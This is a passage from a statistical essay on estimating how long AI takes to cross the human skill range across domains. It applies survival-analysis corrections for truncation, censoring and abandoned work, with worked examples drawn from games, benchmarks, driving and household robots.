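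Some researchers instead condition on the finishing date. Verity and colleagues did this for 24 early COVID-19 deaths in China and estimated a mean of 19 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 50. This method remains valid when the chance of inclusion depends on the finishing date, so it would suit a list whose compiler includes recent crossings more readily than old ones. But it requires knowing how fast the number of starts is growing. A long list of finished crossings that average 12 years is equally consistent with a true mean of 12 years and no growth in starts, or a true mean of 30 years and 5% annual growth.

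Epidemiologists can usually use other data to estimate how fast an epidemic is growing. There is no comparable count of the domains AI entered each year, so the conditional likelihood is safer for estimating crossing times.

### Working down from the longest crossing

Analysts can use the conditional likelihood without assuming that crossing times follow an exponential or any other particular distribution. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, the usual tool for estimating a survival function without such an assumption, starts at entry and multiplies the chances of remaining uncrossed through each successive year. Calculating those chances requires knowing how many domains were still uncrossed at each point, which a list of finished crossings does not show.

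Lagakos and colleagues got around the problem by reversing time, which turns right truncation into left truncation. Lynden-Bell had already published a version of the Kaplan-Meier estimator in 1971 to handle left truncation in a sample of quasars. The calculation starts with the longest crossing and works down. At each length t, it estimates the chance that a crossing took exactly t years, given that it took no more than t. The continuous version of this chance is the reverse-time hazard, which Liu, Chan and Chen (2023) define as f(t) / F(t) in *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation*.

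Consider five invented domains on a list that closes in 2026.

| Entry date | Crossing time | Year finished | Years available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 40 years | 2006 | 60 |
| 1976 | 20 years | 1996 | 50 |
| 1996 | 10 years | 2006 | 30 |
| 2006 | 15 years | 2021 | 20 |
| 2016 | 5 years | 2021 | 10 |

The longest crossing took 40 years. An estimate of how common such crossings are should count only domains that would have been on the list even if their crossings had taken 40 years. AI entered the human range early enough in only two of the five domains, in 1966 and 1976. One crossing took 40 years and the other took less, so the estimated share of crossings that took less than 40 years is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

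The next longest crossing took 20 years. The 1966 domain is excluded because it took longer, and the 2016 domain because it had only ten years available. That leaves the domains from 1976, 1996 and 2006, the last of which had exactly 20 years available. One of the three took 20 years, so the next factor is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The share of crossings that took less than 20 years is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

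| Crossing time | Domains compared | Factor | Share that took less time | Share that took this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1966, 1976 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 20 years | 1976, 1996, 2006 | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 15 years | 1996, 2006 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 10 years | 1996, 2016 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 5 years | 2016 | 1 − 1/1 = 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

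The last column shows the weight of each crossing time. The corrected mean is 40 × 1/2 + 20 × 1/6 + 15 × 1/6 + 10 × 1/12 + 5 × 1/12, or 27.1 years. The plain mean, which gives every domain a weight of 1/5, is 18 years. The correction raises the weight of the 40-year crossing to 1/2 because the three later domains could not have appeared on the list if their crossings had taken that long.

The estimated share crossed within 20 years is 50%, but with only five domains this is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the formula from Seaman and colleagues, runs from under 1% to 91%. Even this range is only a rough guide, since the formula is meant for large samples.

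Removing one domain also changes the result drastically. Without the 1966 domain, the corrected mean falls to 14.2 years. Without the 1976 domain, only the 1966 domain remains for comparison at 40 years, so the first factor is zero and the estimated time for every crossing is 40 years.

### Crossings longer than the record

In the worked example, an estimated 100% of domains are crossed within 40 years, but this estimate applies only to crossings short enough to have been on the list. Because no domain had more than 60 years available, the list gives no information about how many domains take longer than that, or how many AI never crosses.

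Two very different populations could produce these data. In the first, AI crosses every domain within 60 years, and the crossing times have the shares in the last column of the table. In the second, AI crosses only one domain in ten within 60 years, with crossing times in the same relative proportions, and the other nine take longer or are never crossed. The domain from 2006 took 15 years and had 20 available. In the first population, its contribution to the conditional likelihood is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. In the second, both numbers are ten times smaller, 1/60 and 1/20, so the ratio is still 1/3.

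The same cancellation happens for every domain, so the two populations have exactly the same likelihood. Seaman and colleagues show that the cancellation happens in the joint likelihood too. A list of a thousand finished crossings would give much more precise relative proportions but would not help tell the two populations apart.

A compiler can still show how the results depend on the missing share. For the invented data, the estimates scale as follows.

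| Assumed share crossed within 60 years | Crossed within 10 years | Crossed within 20 years | Crossed within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for right-truncated data, defines positivity as the assumption that no case takes longer than the longest time available, and warns that "positivity cannot be tested". Support for it has to come from knowledge of the subject. If AI had entered many domains before 1970 and crossed the human range in all of them within 15 years, that would suggest that long crossings are rare. But a separate group with much longer times could still be missing, as Seaman and colleagues point out about COVID-19 patients on ventilators.

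Using only finished cases can also hide differences between groups. The *coxrt vignette* includes a simulation in which two groups with clearly different durations look almost identical when only short durations can enter the data. In a list of finished AI crossings, board games and image tasks could look equally fast for this reason if AI had only recently entered the human range in all of them.

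### How a fitted curve fills the gap

An analyst who assumes a particular shape for the distribution, such as an exponential or a gamma, can estimate the missing share by fitting that curve to the finished cases. But the estimate comes from extending the curve beyond the longest time available, where there are no data to check it.

For the five invented domains, no finite mean of an exponential distribution maximizes the conditional likelihood. If crossings are extremely slow, the recorded ones take on average half the years available, which is 30, 25, 15, 10 and 5 years for the five domains, or 85 in total. The actual total is 90, higher than any exponential distribution predicts, so the fit keeps improving as the mean increases. At a mean of 100 years, the likelihood is 92% of the value it approaches as the mean increases without limit, compared with 60% at 30 years and only 4% at ten years.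 The data are therefore evidence against fast crossings but set no upper limit on the mean.

The reverse-time estimate from the same data is 27.1 years. It is finite because it averages only crossings short enough to be on the list, while the exponential fit also includes longer ones.

Even with more data, different curves can give different estimates. Seaman and colleagues fitted gamma and log-normal distributions to the British COVID-19 deaths, using several likelihoods. Their estimates of the share of fatal cases in which the patient survived at least 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. The gamma and log-normal curves were much closer for deaths within the first 31 days, so a good fit there could not show which was accurate for longer delays.

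Early estimates of the mean time from infection to AIDS diagnosis also varied widely. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) cites earlier estimates of 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and 15 years. Its own estimates were a mean of 8.2 years and a median of 8.0 for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59. The transfusion record went back only about eight and a half years, so it contained little or no information about the slower half of these cases. Kalbfleisch and Lawless concluded that there were problems in using such data to estimate the total number of infected people and the percentiles of the time to AIDS.

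Later studies followed people whose infection dates were known fairly well. Before effective treatment, the median time to AIDS was 11.0 years for people infected between the ages of 15 and 24, and 7.7 years for those infected between 45 and 54. The estimate by Medley and colleagues was therefore reasonable, though near the low end. We have less reason to expect this method to work as well for AI, because domains probably differ from one another much more than cases of one disease do.

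### The AI Impacts list

The reverse-time estimator can compare two domains only if each could still have been on the list had its crossing taken as long as the other's. Of the AI Impacts domains, only chess (49 years) and draughts (38 years) can be compared, because AI entered the human range in both more than 60 years before 2020. If AI entered the human range in Go in 1987, it had only 33 years to cross it by 2020, too few for a crossing as long as that of draughts. StarCraft had too few years for a crossing as long as Go's, and ImageNet had too few for a crossing as long as StarCraft's.

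At 49 years, the comparison includes chess and draughts, and the factor is 1/2. At 38 years, only draughts remains, so the factor is 1 − 1/1 = 0 and all shorter crossings get a weight of zero. The corrected mean is therefore 43.5 years, the average of chess and draughts, while the plain mean for the five domains is 28.2 years.

Three-year crossings are possible, since the list contains one. The estimator gives them no weight because every domain that AI crossed in less than 38 years had fewer than 38 years available. The data therefore cannot show how common short crossings are relative to long ones, and the likelihood is highest when short ones are vanishingly rare.

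Better dates would not solve the problem. AI entered the human range in Go between 1968, the year Grace gives for the first Go program, and 1987. StarCraft and ImageNet get no weight whichever entry date one picks between those years. Adding diabetic retinopathy does not change this, whether one takes its crossing time to be Johnson's ten years or the 20 years between the first and last programs.

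Statisticians call such gaps holes, or empty inner risk sets. *The central limit theorem under random truncation* (Stute and Wang, 2008) describes the equivalent problem for left-truncated data, where the estimator wrongly gives no weight to anything beyond the first hole. *On the probability of holes in truncated samples* proves that the chance of a hole approaches zero as the sample grows, so holes are mainly a problem for short lists.

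Estimates from larger samples can also be imprecise. Stute and Wang simulated exponential lifetimes with a true mean of 1 and truncation that removed half the cases. With ten observed cases, the mean squared error of the estimated mean was 0.93, so a typical error was almost as large as the mean. A modified estimator that adds one to the number of cases compared at each step reduced the mean squared error to 0.56. With 100 cases, the two estimators were almost equally good, but a typical error was still more than 40% of the true mean.

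When data on long times are scarce, Seaman and colleagues advise estimating only the distribution of shorter times. They limited this part of their COVID-19 analysis to deaths within 31 days so that there were at least 20 people to compare at the upper limit. On the AI Impacts list, no limit would leave more than two domains to compare.

The list also cannot be used to test the estimator's main assumption, that crossing times have not changed over the years. The *coxrt vignette* recommends testing this with Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. A version for truncated data counts only pairs of domains in which each could still have been on the list if it had taken as long to cross as the other. Chess and draughts are the only such pair among the five domains, and AI entered them about a year apart.

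## Counting domains that are still in progress

A compiler can estimate how common long crossings are by recording the domains where AI has entered the human range but not yet crossed it, along with the finished crossings. A list of finished crossings alone cannot show this. Nobody knows how long the unfinished crossings will take, but the years each has already lasted are evidence because they set a minimum for its total length.

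### What an unfinished domain adds

Suppose AI entered a domain in 2006 and has still not crossed it when the list closes in 2026. Its crossing time is more than 20 years, which has probability S(20), the survival function at 20 years. If crossing times are exponential with a mean of ten years, S(20) is 13.5%. If the mean is 30 years, it is 51%. This one unfinished domain favours the longer mean by almost four to one. A domain that AI entered in 2025 provides very little evidence about the mean, because nearly every domain would still be uncrossed after one year under either assumption.

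Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, multiply together the density f(t) for each finished case and S(c) for each unfinished one, where c is the time elapsed so far. A list of only finished crossings requires dividing each density by the chance of finishing before the closing date, but that isn't needed here because the data now include domains whether or not AI has crossed the human range in them.

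Leaving out unfinished domains makes crossings look too short, and so does recording them as crossed on the closing date. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the error from leaving cases out by simulating 1,000 cases with a true median of 25 years, about 31% of them unfinished. Without the unfinished cases, the estimated median was 22.1 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which includes them, gave 25.1. The error was larger for slow cases. A quarter of the true times exceeded 35.4 years, but the estimate of that threshold from finished cases alone was 30.4.

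The Kaplan-Meier estimator works upward from the shortest crossing. Its formula is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / rⱼ),

where the product covers every crossing time tⱼ up to t. Here dⱼ is the number of domains that AI crossed after exactly tⱼ years, and rⱼ is the number that were still uncrossed and under observation just before then.

The five invented domains from the reverse-time example have crossing times of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 years. This example adds three unfinished ones, which AI entered in 1971, 2001 and 2014. By 2026 their crossings have lasted 55, 25 and 12 years.

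| Years since entry | Domains uncrossed and under observation | Crossings | Factor | Share not yet crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 45% |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 22.5% |

The 2014 domain counts only in the first two rows, because nobody can yet know whether AI will cross it within 15 years. The median crossing time is 20 years, compared with 15 for the finished domains alone. The estimated 55% crossed within 20 years is a share of all domains AI entered, including any it will never cross. The curve ends at 22.5% because AI has not crossed the 1971 domain after 55 years. The estimator therefore gives no mean crossing time without an assumption about the remaining 22.5%.

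The method assumes that domains which drop out early would have behaved like those that stayed. This is reasonable if they drop out only because the list closes and crossing times have not changed over the years. If AI has become faster, the curve combines slower crossings from earlier years with faster recent ones. In the table, the factor at 40 years comes entirely from domains that AI entered in 1966 and 1971, so it may be a poor guide to a domain that AI enters today. Domains that people stopped working on raise a harder problem, because the work may have stopped for reasons related to its difficulty.

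If the hazard h is constant, a domain crossed after t years contributes h × e^(−ht) to the likelihood, and one still uncrossed after c years contributes e^(−hc). With d crossings and a total of Y years at risk, counting the years in every domain between AI's entry and its crossing or the end of observation, the likelihood is h^d × e^(−hY). This is largest when h = d / Y, so the estimated mean crossing time, 1 / h, is Y / d.

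The five finished domains took a total of 90 years to cross the human range, and the three unfinished ones have taken 92 years so far. Dividing the combined 182 years by the five finished crossings gives an estimated mean crossing time of 36.4 years, about twice the 18-year mean of the finished crossings alone.

Alligon and colleagues use the same ratio for events that can happen to a patient repeatedly, such as infections, and also calculate it separately for successive periods. In the example, the eight domains spent a combined 122 years at risk during their first 20 years and had four crossings, a hazard of 3.3% a year. After that, they spent a combined 60 years at risk and had one crossing, a hazard of 1.7% a year. The hazard may have halved, but one late crossing is far too little evidence to tell.

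### Recoding the AI Impacts figures

The AI Impacts compilation contains no domain that its compilers described as unfinished. It can still show how much the estimate depends on which crossings count as complete. Without their "over" signs, the headline times are 3 years for ImageNet, 21 for StarCraft, 30 for Go, 30 for draughts and 49 for chess. They add up to 133 years, so five finished crossings give a mean of 26.6 years. (The mean of 28.2 years in the previous section used the more specific figure of 38 years for draughts.)

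If the top of the range is the best human player, AI had not yet crossed the human range in StarCraft when AlphaStar beat MaNa in 2018. The total is still 133 years, but it now includes only four completed crossings, so the mean rises to 33.3 years. The rules of the contest also matter, because, as Korzekwa notes, AlphaStar compares less well with people if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

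Go and draughts each took "over 30" years. If the analyst takes those words literally and enters both as S(30), chess and ImageNet are the only crossings of known length, and the mean is 133 / 2 = 66.5 years.

Johnson's ten years for diabetic retinopathy could instead be counted as "more than 20", because the recorded dates are 20 years apart and weaker programs may have existed before the first one recorded.

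| How the entries count | Five entries | Retinopathy added as 10 years | Retinopathy added as "more than 20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five finished | 26.6 years | 23.8 years | 30.6 years |
| StarCraft unfinished | 33.3 years | 28.6 years | 38.3 years |
| StarCraft unfinished, Go and draughts "more than 30" | 66.5 years | 47.7 years | 76.5 years |

The highest of the nine figures is more than three times the lowest, though all nine are based on the same history of AI. None of them is reliable, because the formula is meant for data in which unfinished domains are as likely to be included as finished ones, and the compilers started from finished ones. Relabelling StarCraft does not add the domains they left out.

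The sample is also tiny. With four crossings in 133 years at risk, the standard 95% confidence interval for an exponential mean runs from 15 to 122 years. With two crossings, it runs from 24 to about 550 years. The exponential model assumes that chess and photo classification share a single constant hazard, which is hard to believe.

### Uncertain dates

The figure of 66.5 years has another fault. AI has finished crossing the human range in Go, and only Grace's entry date is uncertain. That date lies between 1968 and 1987, so the crossing took between 30 and 49 years. This is *interval censoring*, which means that the exact time is unknown but lies between two known limits.

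The likelihood term for Go is then F(49) − F(30), the probability of a crossing time between 30 and 49 years. Including the upper limit changes which mean the data favour. A crossing of more than 30 years has a probability of 37% if the mean is 30 years and 74% if it is 100 years, so the lower limit alone favours the 100-year mean by two to one. A crossing of between 30 and 49 years has a probability of 17% with the 30-year mean and 13% with the 100-year mean, so the two limits together slightly favour the 30-year mean.

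For draughts, it is uncertain both when AI entered the human range and when it left. The first program ran in 1951, and AI Impacts infers that AI had passed beginners before 1961. In 1962 Samuel's program beat a player who became Connecticut champion four years later. In 1994 Chinook was only close to the best player's level. It drew six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. By 2007 researchers had worked out how to never lose from the starting position, a result no human can improve on. The crossing therefore took between 33 years (1961 to 1994) and 56 years (1951 to 2007).

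If we use these limits for Go and draughts and count StarCraft as still unfinished, the mean of the best-fitting exponential distribution for the five domains is about 39 years instead of 66.5. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the figures in the table, but it uses what is known about the dates.

The formula F(49) − F(30) assumes that AI was equally likely to enter the range at any time between 1968 and 1987. *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* (Arntzen, Fiocco and Geskus, 2024) discusses the same assumption for people who know only roughly when they caught COVID-19. When infection is more likely late in the possible period, as in a growing epidemic, the assumption makes incubation times look too long. It would also make AI's time in the human range look too long for Go if early programs played very badly and only the later ones could beat a beginner.

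Analysts sometimes avoid the problem by keeping only cases with precise dates. In an Italian study of mpox that Arntzen and colleagues cite, this left 30 of the first 255 confirmed cases. But people remember recent events more precisely. Someone who fell ill three days after a party can name the date of exposure more easily than someone who fell ill after two weeks, so the precise cases include too many short incubation times. In simulations where recall faded in this way, keeping only the precise cases lowered the estimated median, and the estimate for the slowest 5% even more.

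Old AI programs have the same problem, since many never played in rated tournaments. On the AI Impacts list, ImageNet and StarCraft have the narrowest ranges of possible entry dates, and their mean crossing time is only 12 years. It is better to keep a vague date and record the earliest and latest it could be.

### Driving and household robots

Whether a domain such as driving counts as unfinished depends on where whoever compiles the data puts the top of the human range.

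Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles. The rate for average human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for crashes not reported to police, was 3.77, so Waymo's was 82% lower. The comparison excludes freeways and covers only five metropolitan areas, all without much snow.

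On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), three of them had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and in a separate incident one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had once already in 2026 after similar incidents in May.

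Waymo then announced two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one fault was that cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo's cars can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver and still fail at something we expect learner drivers to do.

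| Top of the human range in driving | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than the average driver, on city streets where Waymo operates | Crossed |
| Fewer injury crashes than sober, attentive drivers | Unknown |
| Driverless freeway travel as dependable as a competent human's | Unfinished |
| All the roads and weather that experienced drivers can handle | Unfinished |

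The second row is unknown because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo tests how well its cars avoid collisions compared with such drivers, but says it is difficult to produce a crash rate for those drivers.

Even on city streets, the 82% figure does not give the date of the crossing, because it combines miles from several years. In an example on the same site, based on 71.1 million miles, the cars' rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was already 71% below the human rate, so they probably passed the average driver well before June 2026. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes the combined record hard to interpret. Remote staff can also help the cars when they run into trouble, so anyone compiling the data has to decide how much human help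 an AI can receive and still count as having crossed.

Grace described driving as already moving through the human range in January 2015, so by late 2026 AI had been in that range for at least about 12 years. Adding these 12 years to the five AI Impacts entries, all treated as finished, gives a total of 145 years. The mean is 24.2 years if driving counts as a sixth finished crossing (145/6) and 29.0 years if it counts as unfinished (145/5).

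It is unclear whether AI has even begun to cross the human range in housework. 1X sells a humanoid home robot called NEO for $20,000, but Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, likewise expected operators to steer the first robots in American homes. Chores that an operator completes this way are evidence of what the robot's body can do, but they are little evidence of what AI can do. NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

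The robots that completed 12% of household tasks in the paper by Margondai and colleagues may also have been below the level of a human beginner. If AI has not entered the human range in housework, the domain has spent no years at risk and adds nothing to either side of the ratio, however long engineers have worked on it. If the compiler decides that AI entered the range some years ago, for instance in folding laundry, every year since then raises the mean. Settling this would require testing inexperienced people and robots without operators on the same chores.

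### Clocks that start late

Researchers often publish a benchmark when AI is already inside the human range. Suppose AI enters the human range in 2006, a benchmark appears in 2016, and AI passes the best humans in 2021. Someone who measures from the benchmark's publication records five years for a crossing that took 15.

Retinopathy may be a case of this, since its record starts just below expert level. The results in between show no steady trend that could be extended backwards to estimate an earlier entry date. Johnson lists programs that caught 86% of diseased cases and correctly cleared 77% of healthy ones in 2007, 97% and 59% in 2013, and 94% and 72% in 2016. The first program, from 1996, correctly cleared a larger share of healthy cases than any of these three, though the programs were not all tested on the same images.

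A late start also affects which domains are in the data. If AI had already crossed the range by 2016, researchers would have had less reason to publish a benchmark that year, so domains that AI crosses quickly can go unrecorded. This effect, called left truncation, makes crossings look too long if the compiler finds the true entry dates but treats the domains as if someone had been tracking them since those dates.

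The remedy is to count each domain only from its age when observation began. The domain from 2006 was ten years old when its benchmark appeared, so it belongs among the uncrossed domains in the Kaplan-Meier table only from year 10 to year 15. It can't be used to estimate the hazard in the first ten years, because it would not be in the data if AI had crossed it then. Its term in the likelihood is f(15) / S(10), the probability of a 15-year crossing given that the first ten years passed without one. If a domain also entered at year 10 but was still uncrossed after c years, its term would be S(c) / S(10).

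If the hazard is constant, f(15) / S(10) equals h × e^(−5h), the same as for a domain that AI entered in 2016 and crossed in five years. The exponential estimate therefore works with benchmark dates alone, even if the date AI entered the range is unknown. If the hazard changes with the time AI has spent in the range, benchmark dates are no longer enough. A benchmark that covers only the last stretch below expert level can then provide little information about how long the whole range takes to cross.

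Alligon and colleagues simulated late observation with the same true median of 25 years. About 42% of cases finished before observation began and so never entered the data. The estimated median was 31.3 years when this was ignored and 24.4 years after adjusting the number of cases under observation. The error was larger in their French registry of immune disorders, which people can join only after a diagnosis. For one group of disorders, the estimated age by which 30% of patients had died was 62.3 years with the adjustment and 75.0 without it.

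Left and right truncation can occur in the same data. Arntzen and colleagues note that early COVID-19 studies of travellers from Wuhan included only people who had no symptoms when they left the city. People with short incubation periods had often fallen ill before travelling, so they were left out. In simulations, ignoring this made the estimated median incubation period several days too long. Overton and colleagues' early correction dealt with right truncation, but their data on 65 Wuhan travellers may also have been left-truncated, which biases estimates in the opposite direction. A list of recent AI benchmarks can have both problems, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

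### Sampling the domains in progress today

A compiler who notices that a list contains only finished crossings might add unfinished ones. These will mostly be slow domains, because a slow domain stays in progress longer and is more likely to be in progress on the day the compiler looks.

Suppose that AI enters the human range in 20 new domains each year from 1966 to 2026. Ten of each year's domains are fast, and AI takes exactly five years to cross the range in them. The other ten are slow and take exactly 50 years.

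| Group of domains | Fast | Slow | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that AI entered | 600 | 600 | 27.5 years |
| Finished by 2026 | 550 | 100 | 11.9 years |
| In progress in 2026 | 50 | 500 | 45.9 years, once finished |

The fast domains still in progress are those that AI entered in the past five years, and the slow ones are those it entered in the past 50. Slow domains are half of all entries but 91% of those in progress. If the number of entries had grown by 5% a year, more of them would be recent, and slow domains would be 81% of those in progress.

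With all 1,200 domains, the Kaplan-Meier estimator gives the true mean of 27.5 years. One hundred domains are less than five years old in 2026, which leaves 1,100 to compare at five years. AI crossed 550 of them at that point, or half. At 50 years, the only domains left to compare are the 100 slow ones from before 1976, and AI crossed all of them. Half of the crossings therefore take five years and half take 50. Dividing total years at risk by crossings gives 31.3 years instead, because the hazard here is far from constant.

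Suppose the compiler has only the 550 domains in progress in 2026 and follows them until 2036. AI crosses the 50 fast ones when each is five years old. If the compiler treats all 550 as having been under observation since entry, AI appears to cross only 9% of them within five years. The correct calculation leaves out the 450 slow domains that were already more than five years old in 2026. That leaves 50 fast domains and 50 slow ones, so the share crossed within five years is again one half.

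Driving and housework come from this kind of sample. People think of them as unfinished today partly because they have been difficult for so long. The GPQA science questions were in progress for only about a year after publication, so a compiler who looked for unfinished domains at the end of 2026 would miss them. Adding a few famous unfinished domains to a list of famous finished ones therefore does not produce a fair sample. The compiler would have sought out the slow cases, and their number would depend on how long the search lasted.

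## Stalled and abandoned domains

The Kaplan-Meier estimator treats an abandoned domain the same as one still in progress when the list closed. It assumes that AI would have gone on to cross either at the same rate as the domains still under observation. But researchers who give up usually know how the work is going, so censoring at abandonment may be informative and bias the estimate. A stall can cause this bias by leading people to stop work, but not while they keep working and recording results, because the years without a crossing still count.

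### Why people stop

Many teams quit because progress is slow. In the domains they abandon, AI would have taken longer than average to cross the human range, so an estimate of crossing time that treats these domains like the others will be too low.

A publicised win tends to have the opposite effect. A company whose program has just beaten a well-known professional has less to gain from beating the world's best player a year later. If it stops there, AI is often already near the top of the human range and would have needed less additional time to finish the crossing than in other uncrossed domains of the same age. The Kaplan-Meier estimate therefore makes crossings look too long. The bias reverses if someone compiling the data mistakes the publicised win for the end of the crossing and records a finished time that is too short.

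Work on a domain can also stop because its funding moves elsewhere. If a company closes a laboratory for reasons unrelated to its results, the domains it drops are probably typical and cause little bias. But managers often cut funding for projects that look unpromising, and in those cases the underlying reason is slow progress.

Sometimes AI development continues but measurement stops, as with the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's older question-answering tests. AI may then pass the best humans without anyone recording it.

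### StarCraft, Dota 2 and bridge

StarCraft is hard to classify as crossed, abandoned or in progress. The version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa in December 2018 had advantages over a human player. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a later version that saw the game through a camera view, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. This version played anonymously on the official server and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

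At that level, AlphaStar was still short of the best human. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, so more than a hundred people could have been at or above its level, and judged that it could not beat the best players. Dario Wünsch, a professional who advised DeepMind, said that it "doesn't feel superhuman". In exhibition games later in 2019, AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one. Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, so these five games do not settle whether AlphaStar was better than the best human.

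Joshua Hayward, then the top player in the UK, thought AlphaStar needed more time. Film Stories' *AlphaStar AI scores Grandmaster rank in StarCraft 2* quotes him as saying it would be disappointing if the project did not continue. DeepMind does not seem to have announced the end of the project, but *Learning to Play*, a textbook from October 2026, still cites the test matches of December 2018 as AlphaStar's wins over top players.

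Other groups have kept working on StarCraft. *Adaptive Command* (2025) mentions impressive results against professionals by a later program, ROA-Star. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra to plan strategy while a faster model chose each action. Neither model had extra training for the game. Together they won both their games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, and lost their only game against the next level, which can see more of the map than a player can. They played no humans, so we cannot tell from these games whether AI has passed the best players. But the models cost less than four dollars a game to run, so work on an abandoned domain can resume without a large dedicated project.

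Korzekwa lists StarCraft as crossed after 21 years, but in 2026 a compiler could also list it as abandoned after 21 years or as still in progress after 28. Across the five AI Impacts entries, counting StarCraft as unfinished after 21 years raises the mean crossing time from 26.6 to 33.3 years. Counting it as unfinished after 28 years raises the mean only to 35.0, so the mean depends much more on whether StarCraft counts as crossed than on whether work on it counts as stopped.

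AI's win at Dota 2, a game for teams of five, was clearer but came under narrower conditions. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, with both sides choosing from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then ended the program's competitive matches before it had beaten the best humans at the full game.

Bridge has attracted far less money and attention. In 2022 the program NooK outscored eight world champions at card play, but the contest left out bidding, a large part of the game. The win therefore supports recording a crossing only for card play.

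### Benchmarks that go quiet

The end of a famous game-playing project is reported in the news, but for most tests the only sign that work has ended is that new results stop appearing. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language processing and computer vision, using data from the website Papers with Code. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The rest had too few results to show whether AI was improving steadily, had stalled or was no longer being tested.

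These figures are evidence of how often people have stopped measuring, but not of how often they stopped before AI reached the human level, because the vast majority of the benchmarks have no carefully established expert score.

Among tests with enough results, a common pattern was early improvement followed by a long halt. Ott and colleagues give three possible causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the highest level the test allows. The first is a stall and the second is abandonment. In the third case, AI may have finished crossing the human range. The curve of best scores is flat in all three cases, so someone compiling the data cannot tell from its shape which label to use.

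Some score curves stay flat for a while and then rise. Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 score curves by shape, using only those with at least five record results over at least a year. Of these, 460 resembled continuous growth, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 changed little before rising sharply. Some of the 378 might also have risen again if the data had covered more years. When the data end during a stall, its length is right-censored and we can't tell whether it is permanent.

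A benchmark can also look abandoned because of gaps in the records. Ott and colleagues call a benchmark "disbanded" if it has no results from a given year onwards. They found the most in 2021, but attribute this partly to the end of their data, where a benchmark between two results looks the same as one that everyone has dropped. They also estimate that Papers with Code covered only about a third of the papers with record-setting results. That estimate rests on 14 such papers in a sample of 365, so the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to about a half. Researchers could therefore have kept improving on a benchmark for years after its last entry on the site.

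According to *Papers with Code* (2026) by Codesota, a site that tracks similar results, Meta shut down Papers with Code, which it owned, without notice on 24–25 July 2025, and 9,327 leaderboards disappeared from their original address. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves the old evaluation tables. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, announced a revival at a new address, with about 3,000 results by late May 2026. Niels uses AI agents to extract results from papers and checks them personally.

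The shutdown had nothing to do with the difficulty of any benchmark, so an analyst can treat it as a closing date for the whole archive. The lack of results since July 2025 does not show that researchers abandoned a benchmark. The revived site may introduce a different selection effect, because Niels started with models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. If the developers of those models no longer report a benchmark, its newer results could be missing even if other researchers still use it.

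### Ten domains, four treatments

In a hypothetical set of ten domains, AI crossed the human range in four, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. People abandoned three others after 8 years, and the remaining three are still in progress after 30. The estimated crossing times depend heavily on what one assumes about the abandoned domains.

| Treatment | Median crossing time | Share crossed by year 30 |
|---|---|---|
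| Use only the four finished domains | 10 years | 100% |
| Assume AI would have crossed the abandoned domains at the same rate as the others | 20 years | 55% |
| Assume AI was about to cross the abandoned domains | 10 years | 70% |
| Assume AI would never have crossed the abandoned domains | More than 30 years | 40% |

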